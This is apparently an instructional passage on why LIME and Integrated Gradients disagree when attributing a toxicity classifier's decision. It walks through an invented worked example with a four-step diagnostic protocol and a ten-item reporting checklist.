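Averaging repeated runs of one sampled method is much easier to justify than averaging different methods, because the runs estimate the same scores. If each run uses a different seed, their random errors are independent, so averaging reduces them. It doesn't remove any bias that the runs share.

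Averaging also hides the disagreement from the reader. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study proposed combining two explanations by noting the features they agreed on and adding that age "might be doing weird things". This is more informative than an average because a developer can see which feature to investigate.

### A protocol for investigating disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose looking for the cause of a disagreement before drawing any conclusion from it. Their protocol has four steps:

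1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units.
2. Compare how the methods define an absent feature, including their baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all these points and still differ.

Their paper has no worked example for text, so this one is invented. A classifier labels a 60-word comment containing the phrase "you pathetic numbskull" as toxic. A developer runs LIME and Integrated Gradients with different settings, then follows the protocol. The table shows the scores of four words before and after.

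| Word | LIME, before | Integrated Gradients, before | LIME, after | Integrated Gradients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbskull | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 (three pieces) | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| pathetic | 0.09 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| you | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Tuesday | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIME initially ranks "numbskull" first, while Integrated Gradients ranks "pathetic" first. LIME explains the probability of "toxic" and scores whole words, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the raw score and scores the pieces of "numbskull" separately. The developer switches LIME to the raw score and adds up the Integrated Gradients scores for the pieces. "Numbskull" then gets 2.10 from Integrated Gradients, and both methods rank it first.

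In the second step, the practitioner finds that LIME replaces words with mask tokens, while Integrated Gradients uses padding tokens as its baseline. The raw score is 2.5 for the comment, −1.1 for a text of padding tokens and −2.0 for a text of mask tokens. Switching Integrated Gradients to the mask baseline raises the sum of its scores from 3.6 to 4.5 and the score for "you" from 0.30 to 0.75.

In the third step, the developer increases LIME's masked copies from 100 to several thousand and repeats the run with different seeds. The score for "Tuesday" disappears, so it was sampling noise. Integrated Gradients is simpler to check because its scores should add up to 4.5. If they add up to only 4.2, the program needs more integration steps.

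One difference remains. LIME ranks "you" above "pathetic", and Integrated Gradients ranks them the other way round. Under the protocol this is a substantive disagreement, but neither method has made a mistake. In this example the raw score is

$$f = -2 + p + 2q + 1.5\,yq,$$

where $p$, $q$ and $y$ equal 1 when "pathetic", "numbskull" and "you" are present. The insult counts for more when it is aimed at "you". Masking "you" alone lowers the raw score by 1.5, and masking "pathetic" alone lowers it by 1. LIME reproduces these effects because its kernel, in this example, gives nearly all the weight to copies with one word missing. Integrated Gradients brings in all the words together and splits the 1.5 equally between "you" and "numbskull".

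The protocol misses this cause because its second step covers only baselines and the meaning of absence. Sarpong and Commey say elsewhere in the paper that disagreement is informative only if the methods also share a path and a distribution of altered inputs. LIME and Integrated Gradients can't meet that condition, since LIME has no path. Infidelity doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because which method scores lower depends on how the words are masked. Masking each of the three words in the phrase separately gives an average infidelity of 0 for LIME and 0.375 for Integrated Gradients. Masking all three at once gives 2.25 for LIME and 0 for Integrated Gradients.

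Running the model on the texts in question would also help here. Masking "you" lowers the raw score from 2.5 to 1.0 when "numbskull" is in the comment, but has no effect when "numbskull" is already masked. The developer now knows that the two words interact, which neither list of scores shows. *XALIGN* (2026) similarly argues that disagreement can offer insight into a model and that visual tools should help people explore it.

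A moderator handling an appeal may not need this extra step. If the classifier calls a comment toxic whenever the raw score is above zero, only masking "numbskull", of the three single changes, reverses the label, and both methods already rank that word first.

### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. For Integrated Gradients in the toxicity example, the entries might look like this:

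| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier, its training data, and the raw score for "toxic" |
| Features and display | Whole words, with the scores of their pieces added up and signs kept |
| Baseline | A mask token in place of every word |
| Meaning of absence | The mask token replaces the word |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, 300 steps |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to the change in output |
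| Approximation error | Difference between the sum of the scores and 4.5 |
| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when random numbers replace the model's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.375 for single words, and how far the scores move after a small change to the input |
| Known weaknesses | Texts made up mostly of masks are unusual input, and single-word scores hide interactions |

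The sanity check identifies methods that produce much the same heatmap regardless of what the model has learned. An informative method has to pass it, but a method can respond to the model's weights and still be uninformative.

Much of this information takes little effort to record, and recording it would have prevented some of the confusion in the toxicity example before anyone compared rankings. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an adopted standard. It has no item for the decision the attribution is meant to inform, so the entries above would be the same for a moderator handling an appeal and a developer looking for shortcuts, although the developer also needs to know how "you" and "numbskull" interact.
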